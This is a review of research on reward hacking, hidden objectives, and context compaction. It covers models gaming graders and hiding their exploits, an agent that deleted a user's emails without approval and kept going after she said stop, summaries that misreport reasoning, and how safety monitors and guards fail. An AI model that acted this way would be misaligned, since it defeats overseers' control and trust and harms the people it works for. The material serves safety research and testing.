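To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Larger datasets reduced it further, and the researchers estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. However, reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a method designed to preserve the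 base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

There is no correct answer to whether freedom is greater than love, so neither preference is an error. But a developer who picks a base model for its performance also picks some of its values, probably without knowing it. Christian and colleagues didn't train chatbots on these reward models, so they can't say how much of the difference would appear in ordinary conversations.

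### A model trained to exploit a biased reward model

A more serious possibility is that a frontier model learns what its reward model scores highly and pursues that instead of what the user wants. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) and had four teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages.

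The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Next, they trained it on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of these biases. Finally, they trained it to hide what it was doing when someone asked.

The second stage left out five of the biases, but the model still exploited them more often afterwards, so it had learned something broader than a list of rewarded habits. However, it had read about all five in the first stage. When a prompt described an entirely new bias, attributing it to a reward model made the Llama model only slightly more likely to follow it, and this effect could be chance. In a version that used Claude Haiku, the effect grew by 11 percentage points over training.

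Before the third stage, an automated investigator could get the model to admit its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never admitted it, even when the investigator already knew what it was. Asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation, or to complete a description of an assistant with strange habits, also failed. In Anthropic's original model, these two techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

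Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, and found one feature that became active whenever the model exploited any of several unrelated biases. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They hadn't had teams of auditors investigate this model, so they didn't know whether finding the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

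The experiment shows that a model can exploit a reward model's biases while denying it, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. The 52 biases were fictional, and the researchers taught the model about them and then rewarded it for both exploiting and hiding them.

### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

Flawed scoring can also come from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with graders that the models could fool. The models learned to get high rewards without doing the tasks, which is called *reward hacking*. They then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious actors and undermining safety research. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

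At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned about the graders' loopholes either from invented documents or from a prompt that told them not to use the loopholes. The table shows how often models misbehaved after learning to cheat. The prompt rows show the runs with the most extreme examples.

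| Source of the loopholes | Model | Average of six tests | Disrupting a monitoring system | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
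| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Misalignment did spread, but unevenly. In the run with the highest average, one test accounts for about 84% of the score. Some of the misalignment may not come from cheating, because an Olmo 7B trained with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned. When the researchers combined the prompt with the documents, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned than its baseline.

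The drift penalty, which limits how far training moves a model, also had a side effect. Models trained with it more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. If this also happens in commercial training, a monitor that reads reasoning would miss some of the cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed, and a prompt that described the loopholes. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. Misalignment rose in those runs as the cheating began, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

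Two remedies worked in this setting. The first, closing the loopholes, stopped the cheating and kept misalignment low. The second, *inoculation prompting*, means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable for this task. The model still cheats, but because it has permission, it seems less likely to learn that it is a model that breaks rules. Its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. Anthropic had also found that both remedies worked, and that more varied safety training did too. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

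Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was higher (0.37–0.55 across runs) than that of cheating models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt (0.25–0.36). Part of the difference existed before the coding tasks began. A developer who relied on the model's stated attitude would have expected a lower score.

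### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 requests in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison scored 84.1%.

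The benchmark is good at predicting how reward models perform in one use, *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well than they predicted best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good results. Some with higher scores did much worse because they came from a different model family than the language model or had learned from different kinds of requests. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, but training changes its answers, so the reward model eventually has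 to score answers that may not resemble those in the benchmark.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse training results. *R-Align* (2026) trained one model with each of two judges that had similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model kept improving while the other model's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), answers grew longer and longer during training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

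Malik and colleagues' results suggest choosing a reward model from the same line as the model being trained. But *One Bias After Another* warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of its own base model, which would inflate the scores of a closely related headline model. Developers may therefore have to accept less independent scoring to get a better match. Benchmark scores also give little information about values. Christian and colleagues found the split between "Love" and "Freedom" in models they took mostly from the top 20 of the first RewardBench.

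### Rubrics and model judges

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each request. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes uses in medicine, science and other fields. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

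Here, s is the mark for a criterion and w is its weight. A detailed rubric makes the standard clearer, but the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term, for example by making answers longer or more flattering.

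Answers can also score highly by claiming to be correct, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) found with one judge. At one late point in training, all eight answers to the same request received full marks in 41.2% of cases. In those cases, the model could not learn from the rubric score which answers were better, even if some were wrong.

A developer can look for this kind of cheating by adding a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing one suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The comparison doesn't detect a weakness that both judges share, because both scores would rise together.

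### Whether later training and testing can correct a biased reward

Developers may not need an unbiased reward model. They combine several reward signals, train in several stages and test the result, so they have many chances to remove a bias before release. Malik and colleagues' results partly support this, since quite different reward models produced similarly capable headline models. But their tests measured skills, so the models could still have differed in values or honesty.

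Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Reward models tend to treat both length and confidence as signs of quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), fixing a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. A developer who penalises long answers might therefore get shorter ones that sound too certain, and a test that measures only length would show an improvement.

Repairing the reward before training seems safer. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a separate agent searched the training tasks for loopholes, and the developers repaired what it found and repeated the search until it found none. In one earlier case, a model that was supposed to fix a bug had instead downloaded the published fix. The model in training may still find loopholes that the agent missed.

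There is less evidence that later training can repair a model that has already learned to cheat. Both of Jose and Stastny's successful remedies acted during the flawed training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that cheating can also enter through training examples copied from another model. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of these examples contained cheating, and later reward training strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

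Testing has improved since Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave the replicated model a small set of extra weights that switched on only after it had answered, and trained them to review the answer honestly. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. Without these weights, the model never reported exploiting a bias, and an ordinary Llama model detected 46.1% of the answers that did. But half of the test answers exploited a bias. If 1% did, only about one flag in six would be correct.

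*Diff Mining* (2026) instead looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. On a model with the same 52 biases, the tokens it found included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. They also included "AI", which points to what all the biases have in common.

A developer may get worse results than these with a bias that arose by accident. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and found that those trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour. The hidden-objective model first learned its biases from documents, while a model in ordinary reward training learns from the scores its answers receive.

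## Summaries that drop an instruction or misreport reasoning

A bad summary can do damage within minutes, whereas a reward model's bias reaches users only after a training run. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an AI agent to review her inbox and suggest what to delete. The agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw that works through a person's own accounts, deleted hundreds of emails without her approval, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

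### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

According to Yue's posts on X, which Willison reproduces, she had asked the agent for suggestions and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which a summary replaces an agent's history. She wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction.

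Her screenshots show the agent preparing to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to her Mac mini to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent later told her she had a "right to be upset" and promised to save her request as a permanent rule. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* notes that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had already described the tool as unfinished.

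The compaction explanation comes from Yue, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, quoting TechCrunch, says only that she "believes" it. Her screenshots show the agent's commands but not the summary, so outsiders can't check whether the instruction was missing from it. Someone on X suggested that instructions telling the agent to be proactive were to blame instead. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since those messages were new, so that may have been a separate fault.

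An experiment modelled on the incident makes her explanation more plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a simulated inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. Compaction began at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards.

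The researchers used OpenClaw's summarization prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. The summaries still dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept the instruction. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 summaries, each used in five sessions.

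Comparing behaviour before and after compaction also isn't quite fair, because an agent that is still reading an inbox has less reason to start deleting. A better comparison is with sessions where the summary and mailbox were the same but the user repeated the instruction after compaction. Deletions occurred in 13 of those sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder, so losing the instruction probably caused many of the deletions but not all. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

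### How compaction works

A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. An agent's history grows with every file it opens and every command it runs. The *scaffold*, the program that runs the model as an agent, counts the tokens in this history and starts compaction when they reach a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scaffolds set the threshold at about 90–95% of the window.

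The scaffold then prompts a model to summarize the work so far. Developers usually use the model that is doing the task, though a smaller one can save money. The scaffold discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some products also keep the most recent messages. The agent can still read any files it saved to disk.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, language models summarized histories of 100,000 tokens in about 350 to 860 tokens. The summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost as long, so longer histories left much less space for each detail. On one set of agent sessions, the best summarizers kept about 90% of constraints from 10,000-token histories, but far fewer from longer ones.

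A summary can lose a prohibition more easily than a goal because the agent can continue the task without the prohibition. Under one prompt that Wang and colleagues tested, from Anthropic's documentation, the summary should include anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and next steps. That clearly covers "finish the payment page" but may not cover "don't touch the login code." If the summary omits the goal, a half-finished payment page still shows what the user wanted, but the files may not show what the user ruled out.

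An agent that obeys a prohibition may also never mention it again, while each step of the task repeats something about the goal. Wang and colleagues found that stating a constraint several times made it more likely to survive, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Position matters too. In one test, gpt-oss-120b kept 80% of constraints from the last message before compaction, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 36% from the first message, where people often set rules.

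### How often constraints survive

Salle and colleagues report the most realistic figures, from 44 recorded coding sessions. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before compaction, and another checked whether the next summary included them. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge from a different model family. They dropped 6.2% of descriptions of features to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

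Long tasks involve many compactions, and each summary builds on the one before. Salle and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. Three rules against cheating forbid copying the original, using the internet and deriving work from the original. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

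About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions. If each summary had independently dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, only about 3% would have survived. A summarizer that includes a rule once probably tends to include it again, so many rules may be most at risk of being dropped in the first compaction.

A developer could easily miss these losses. Benchmark scores barely changed when Salle and colleagues made compaction more or less frequent for the two large-context models that compacted often enough to test. The scores depend on finishing the task, and the agents' files held most of what they needed to finish it. The dropped rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be more likely to leave it out of its summary.

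Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", into long conversations, research sessions and agent sessions. The summarizers kept 17% of the constraints on average. That average includes two simple methods that kept none, and most of the other summarizers were open models smaller than those in leading products. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Some of the conversations were made by joining more than 100 separate chats on similar topics. But when the researchers used 126 constraints that appeared naturally in software projects, no summarizer kept more than 28.6%.

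*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules after their context is summarized. It used nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and followed each with a request that would break it. Seven models never broke a rule while they could read it in full. After their context was summarized once, they broke the rule 30% of the time. The rate was 38% when the summary dropped the rule and zero when the summary kept it.

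Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a live database. An agent that seems safe in tests of obvious dangers may therefore break a company's own rules.

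As a rough estimate for everyday work, if summaries drop 37% of prohibitions, as in the real coding sessions, and an agent breaks 38% of the dropped ones when a request encourages it to break them, about 14% of such requests would lead to a violation. This estimate combines figures from different models and tasks, and most prohibitions probably never meet such a request.

### The summarizer and the agent

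Chen also had different models write the summary and act on it, using the five company rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 runs for each pair.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked very safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half of the runs when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them. A safety test of GLM alone would have missed this. The summarizer and the agent both matter, since violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Chen therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the summarizer drives the failures, not the agent.

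The best summarizer for one headline model may also be a poor choice for another. Salle and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write summaries for agents reproducing research papers. With Haiku's summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Opus and Haiku come from the same developer, which may explain the difference.

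### Keeping rules out of the summarizer's hands

Asking the summarizer to keep every constraint helps only a little. In the hardest setting Wang and colleagues tested, an explicit request raised retention to at most 37.6%. Users can also label a rule as important, which raised one summarizer's retention from 9% to 22%.

A more reliable method, which Chen calls pinning, is to store the rules separately and add them back word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the history.

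Where the rule is stored strongly affects whether compaction leads to violations. Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the rule in the system prompt, which the scaffold preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory that the scaffold had loaded into the conversation. Saving Yue's request as a permanent rule, as OpenClaw promised, would therefore help only if the scaffold loaded the rule again after each compaction.

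Wang and colleagues used another auxiliary model, a small version of Qwen3.5, to decide which of a user's remarks are standing rules. It reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to a register. The register kept 90–95% of the constraints. In a test where the agent had to choose between two replies, the share of choices that followed the constraint rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. Retention was lowest, at 88%, for constraints on what the agent may do, the kind that Yue had given. The model only adds constraints to the register, so if a user writes "don't delete anything yet" and later gives permission, the old rule stays and the agent has to work out that it no longer applies.

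Saving the full history to a file seems less promising. Salle and colleagues found that it didn't improve task scores. They didn't report whether agents used the file to recover lost rules, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to look for it.

An agent may break a rule even when the rule stays in its context. In the inbox experiment, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the instruction. For actions that are hard to undo, a limit outside the model is safer because it works whether or not the agent remembers the instruction. For example, an email tool could require the user's approval before deleting anything.

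### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Summaries written for people can also mislead. In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarized phone notifications displayed a false headline under the BBC's name. The headline said that Luigi Mangione, charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

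Summaries of a model's reasoning have a similar problem. They appear under the headline model's name, although another model may have written them. Suppose a coding agent reasons that it couldn't run the tests and will assume they pass. If the summary mentions only that the agent considered the tests, the programmer won't learn from it that they weren't run.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate models to summarize reasoning. OpenAI trained one for its o1 model in 2024, and according to its *Deep research system card*, o3-mini with a custom prompt summarizes the reasoning of its research agent. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI companies let customers monitor, found in May 2026 that OpenAI's API returned summaries and the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself.

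Anthropic has gradually shown less of its models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models moved to summaries, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an older documentation page. On newer models, including Fable 5.2, the API now leaves out the summary unless the customer asks for it. Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens either way.

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for returning summaries. It explains elsewhere that it encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation, because distilled models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but encryption also prevents outside checks. A model's developer can still read the original reasoning, as OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra do, so a bad summary needn't affect the developer's monitoring.

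OpenAI has published test results for its summarizers, but they only measure whether a summary contains prohibited content. The *o1 system card* reports that the summarizer introduced such content in 0.06% of cases where the answer had none. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives the summarizer for those models a score of 0.95 for avoiding content that breaks OpenAI's policies. The two figures aren't comparable, because the second also counts summaries of answers that themselves broke the policies. A summary could pass both tests and still leave out the most important step in the reasoning, or present a guess as a fact.

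*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The reasoning summary was empty 50%, 20% and 7% of the time under three different prompts, even though the models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens. Empty summaries are easy to notice, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published tests show how often a summary leaves out or changes something important. Anthropic says in its documentation that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but it gives no measurements.

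Outsiders rarely see the original reasoning, so they can rarely check a summary against it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered some of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning. On a probability puzzle, the model began with an answer it seemed to remember and then checked it, but its visible response opened with a derivation. This example compares the reasoning with the response, not with a summary, but a reader would want a summary to keep details like the seemingly remembered answer.

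Models may also make unfinished work sound more complete than it is. *Danus* (2026), which describes a system of agents for mathematical research, reports that a model left to itself called a proof "essentially complete" when it still depended on an unproved condition. The paper gives no error rate. To address the problem, the system has a separate agent write progress reports using only the problem statement and the results the system has verified. This agent is not allowed to estimate progress in numbers, and if it is unsure whether a result is fully proved, it must report the weaker claim.

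## How to test the whole system

A summary that drops a user's rule does harm only if the agent then breaks the rule and the action classifier fails to block it. Separate tests of the summarizer, the agent and the classifier can't show how often this happens, because each component changes what the next one receives. *RADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating systems built from language models, gives the example of a router that predicts average preferences accurately but sends the most dangerous requests to the cheapest model. Finding such failures requires testing the complete system on the kinds of requests it will get in use.

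### Fixing the configuration

The first step is to settle the configuration and record it, including which settings are on by default. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agents and found that users had to switch on about half of the security mechanisms themselves. A tester who switches everything on may be testing a product that few people use.

The record also needs to include the model version that handled each call, because it may differ from the one the tester requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 to judge agents' actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the switch was visible only in a field of the call's log. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection but 32% in another, so differences in results between the collections could have come partly from the change of judge.

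Testers should also decide in advance what counts as stopping an action, because a monitor may refer an action to a person instead of blocking it. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The 1.4% figure is right only if someone reads each referral before the action runs.

### Listing the harms with STPA

A tester needs a list of harms to test for. Engineers traditionally make one by asking how each part could fail, but a system can also cause an accident when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers expected its landing-leg sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't include this. When it happened, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above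 the surface.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches, has four steps for finding such interactions. Analysts first name the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They then draw the system as control loops, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they work out scenarios in which that could happen.

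STPA can be applied to a coding agent's action classifier. The loss to prevent is the loss of a user's data, and the hazard is that the agent makes a change the user hasn't authorized. The classifier is the controller, the agent and everything it can change are the process, and the control action is a block. STPA considers four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| Problem with the block | Example |
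|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The classifier lets the agent delete a colleague's files |
| Given when harmful | The classifier stops the agent from restoring a backup after a mistaken deletion |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The verdict arrives after the command has run |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | A ban on deletions lapses mid-session, or continues after the user lifts it |

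One scenario for the first row involves no broken component. A user tells the agent not to delete anything until the user has checked a list. Context compaction drops the instruction, and the classifier judges later commands against the shortened history. When the user says "carry on", a deletion looks authorized. The summarizer has produced a short summary as instructed, and the classifier has correctly compared the command with the text it had. One possible fix is to send prohibitions to the classifier by a route that bypasses the summarizer. To test for this failure, the tester gives the rule, forces compaction and then creates a reason to delete something.

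Other analysts have applied STPA to AI systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examined a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis and identified hazards such as unlogged model calls and written rules that change between runs. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers, but warns that STPA takes a lot of expert labour. The method also doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, so the tests are needed for that.

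### Measuring what gets through

An end-to-end test sends harmful requests through the complete system and counts the harmful answers that reach the user. The share that gets through, or leakage, is a sum over the models that can answer:

leakage = r₁a₁m₁ + r₂a₂m₂ + …

For each model, r is the share of harmful requests that the system sends to it, a is the chance that it answers one of them harmfully, and m is the chance that every monitor misses a harmful answer from it. If an input screen blocks some harmful requests first, the values of r add up to less than 100%. For an agent, a and m refer to harmful actions instead of answers.

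In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 harmful requests and has a large and a small model.

| | Large model | Small model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| Harmful answers that no monitor flags | 16 (40%) | 24 (60%) | 40 (50%) |

Forty harmful answers reach users, a leakage of 4%. If the developer had tested only the large model and relied on the monitor's advertised miss rate of 10%, it would have predicted a leakage of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, one eighth of the true figure. Ignoring the small model accounts for a factor of 1.6, because the real rate of harmful answers is 8% rather than 5%. The monitor accounts for a factor of five, because it misses half of the harmful answers these models write rather than 10%. An advertised rate can be this far off if it was measured on easier material,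 as with Karne's guards, which mostly caught requests that the model would refuse anyway.

The small model receives a fifth of the requests but causes three fifths of the leakage. Sending every request to the large model would cut total leakage from 40 to 20, if the large model and the monitors did as well on the redirected requests as they do on the requests the large model already receives.

Leakage also depends on the type of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around an open model. One kind of automated attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model. Another kind got past the same guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Testers should therefore use more than one kind of attack.

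Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 4% chance of getting through, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 34% of the time, compared with about 5% if the chance were 0.5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test begins.

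The same test should count the harmless requests that the system blocks. Suppose an input screen blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, the model refuses 0.3% of the rest, and an output monitor withholds 0.4% of the remaining answers. Together they turn away about 1.2%. The components can interact in ways that this calculation misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their safeguards would together refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but they refused 83%. Testers should also count harmless requests that went to a fallback.

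### Finding which component carries the result

A system that does well end to end may contain a component that contributes nothing, so testers should first measure each component on the cases that reach it. In the invented example, those cases are the 80 harmful answers the two models wrote, which may look quite different from the harmful text in a public benchmark.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. This took almost no effort because the guard always returned the same message, so they could count exact matches in stored responses. When the guard received harmful requests in the disguised form an attacker would send, it blocked 28–30 out of 100, and the models refused another 34–44. When the harmful text was inside an image, the guard blocked none, because it couldn't process images.

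In a third setting, the researchers let the guard read the plain request behind the disguise, and it blocked 98. A deployed guard never sees the plain request, but Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing programs mistakenly provide it. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by giving each component only what it would receive in use.

A guard's contribution also depends on the model behind it. When harmful text was in images and the model usually refused by itself, the system refused 100 of 100 requests with a guard that could read images and 91 with a text-only guard, so the two guards looked almost equally good. With a more permissive model, the image-reading guard cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%, while text-only guards left them at about 60%. A guard that looks adequate in front of the main model may therefore do nothing for a fallback model.

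Removing a component shows what it adds to the rest of the system. Its accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to this. Yang took groups of three language-model judges and counted the dangerous actions that each group missed but an extra component caught. Across four such groups, a set of fixed rules caught 86 of these actions and a fourth judge caught 22. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, still caught nine.

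Removal tests should measure usefulness too. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of six coding agents, blocking network access cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% but also lowered task completion by 24.5 percentage points. A list of forbidden commands reduced attacks and slightly improved completion.

Testers can't remove some components, so they have to swap them for others. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studied a chain in which a summarizer and a memory compressor passed notes to a monitor that approved actions. The summaries often dropped a warning that nobody had verified an authorization and stated plainly that the action was authorized. The researchers replaced the summarizer with a larger model and kept everything else the same. They also restored the warning in some cases, which lowered approval of risky actions by 15–27 percentage points but left it well above the rate for the original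 notes. The lost warning explained only part of the harm, so the summaries' more confident wording may explain some of the rest.

A fair test replaces a router with the single model that a developer would have chosen in advance, since choosing that model in hindsight makes any router look worse. Removing components one at a time can hide the effect of redundant ones. If two guards catch the same 30 requests, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets all 30 through.

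### Outages, updates and live traffic

A tester should switch off each auxiliary model in turn, delay its replies and make it return empty verdicts. The system fails closed if it then blocks the action being checked, and fails open if it allows it. Claude Code's action classifier fails closed, as Yang and colleagues saw when a checker refused to give verdicts. Failing closed isn't always safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

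A single fault can also disable both a component and its safeguard. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft incident in which a faulty battery gave off smoke and also cut power to the equipment for clearing it. An overloaded data centre might take down the main model and its monitor together while a fallback model elsewhere keeps answering. Testers should therefore simulate shared outages.

A monitor can also keep running without receiving the evidence it is meant to check. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) confirmed 18 such cases in software frameworks from 11 groups of projects. In some cases, a change moved the evidence to a field that the monitor didn't read, or made the software produce it only after the check. A simple defence is to regularly send a canary, a harmless test item that the monitor must flag.

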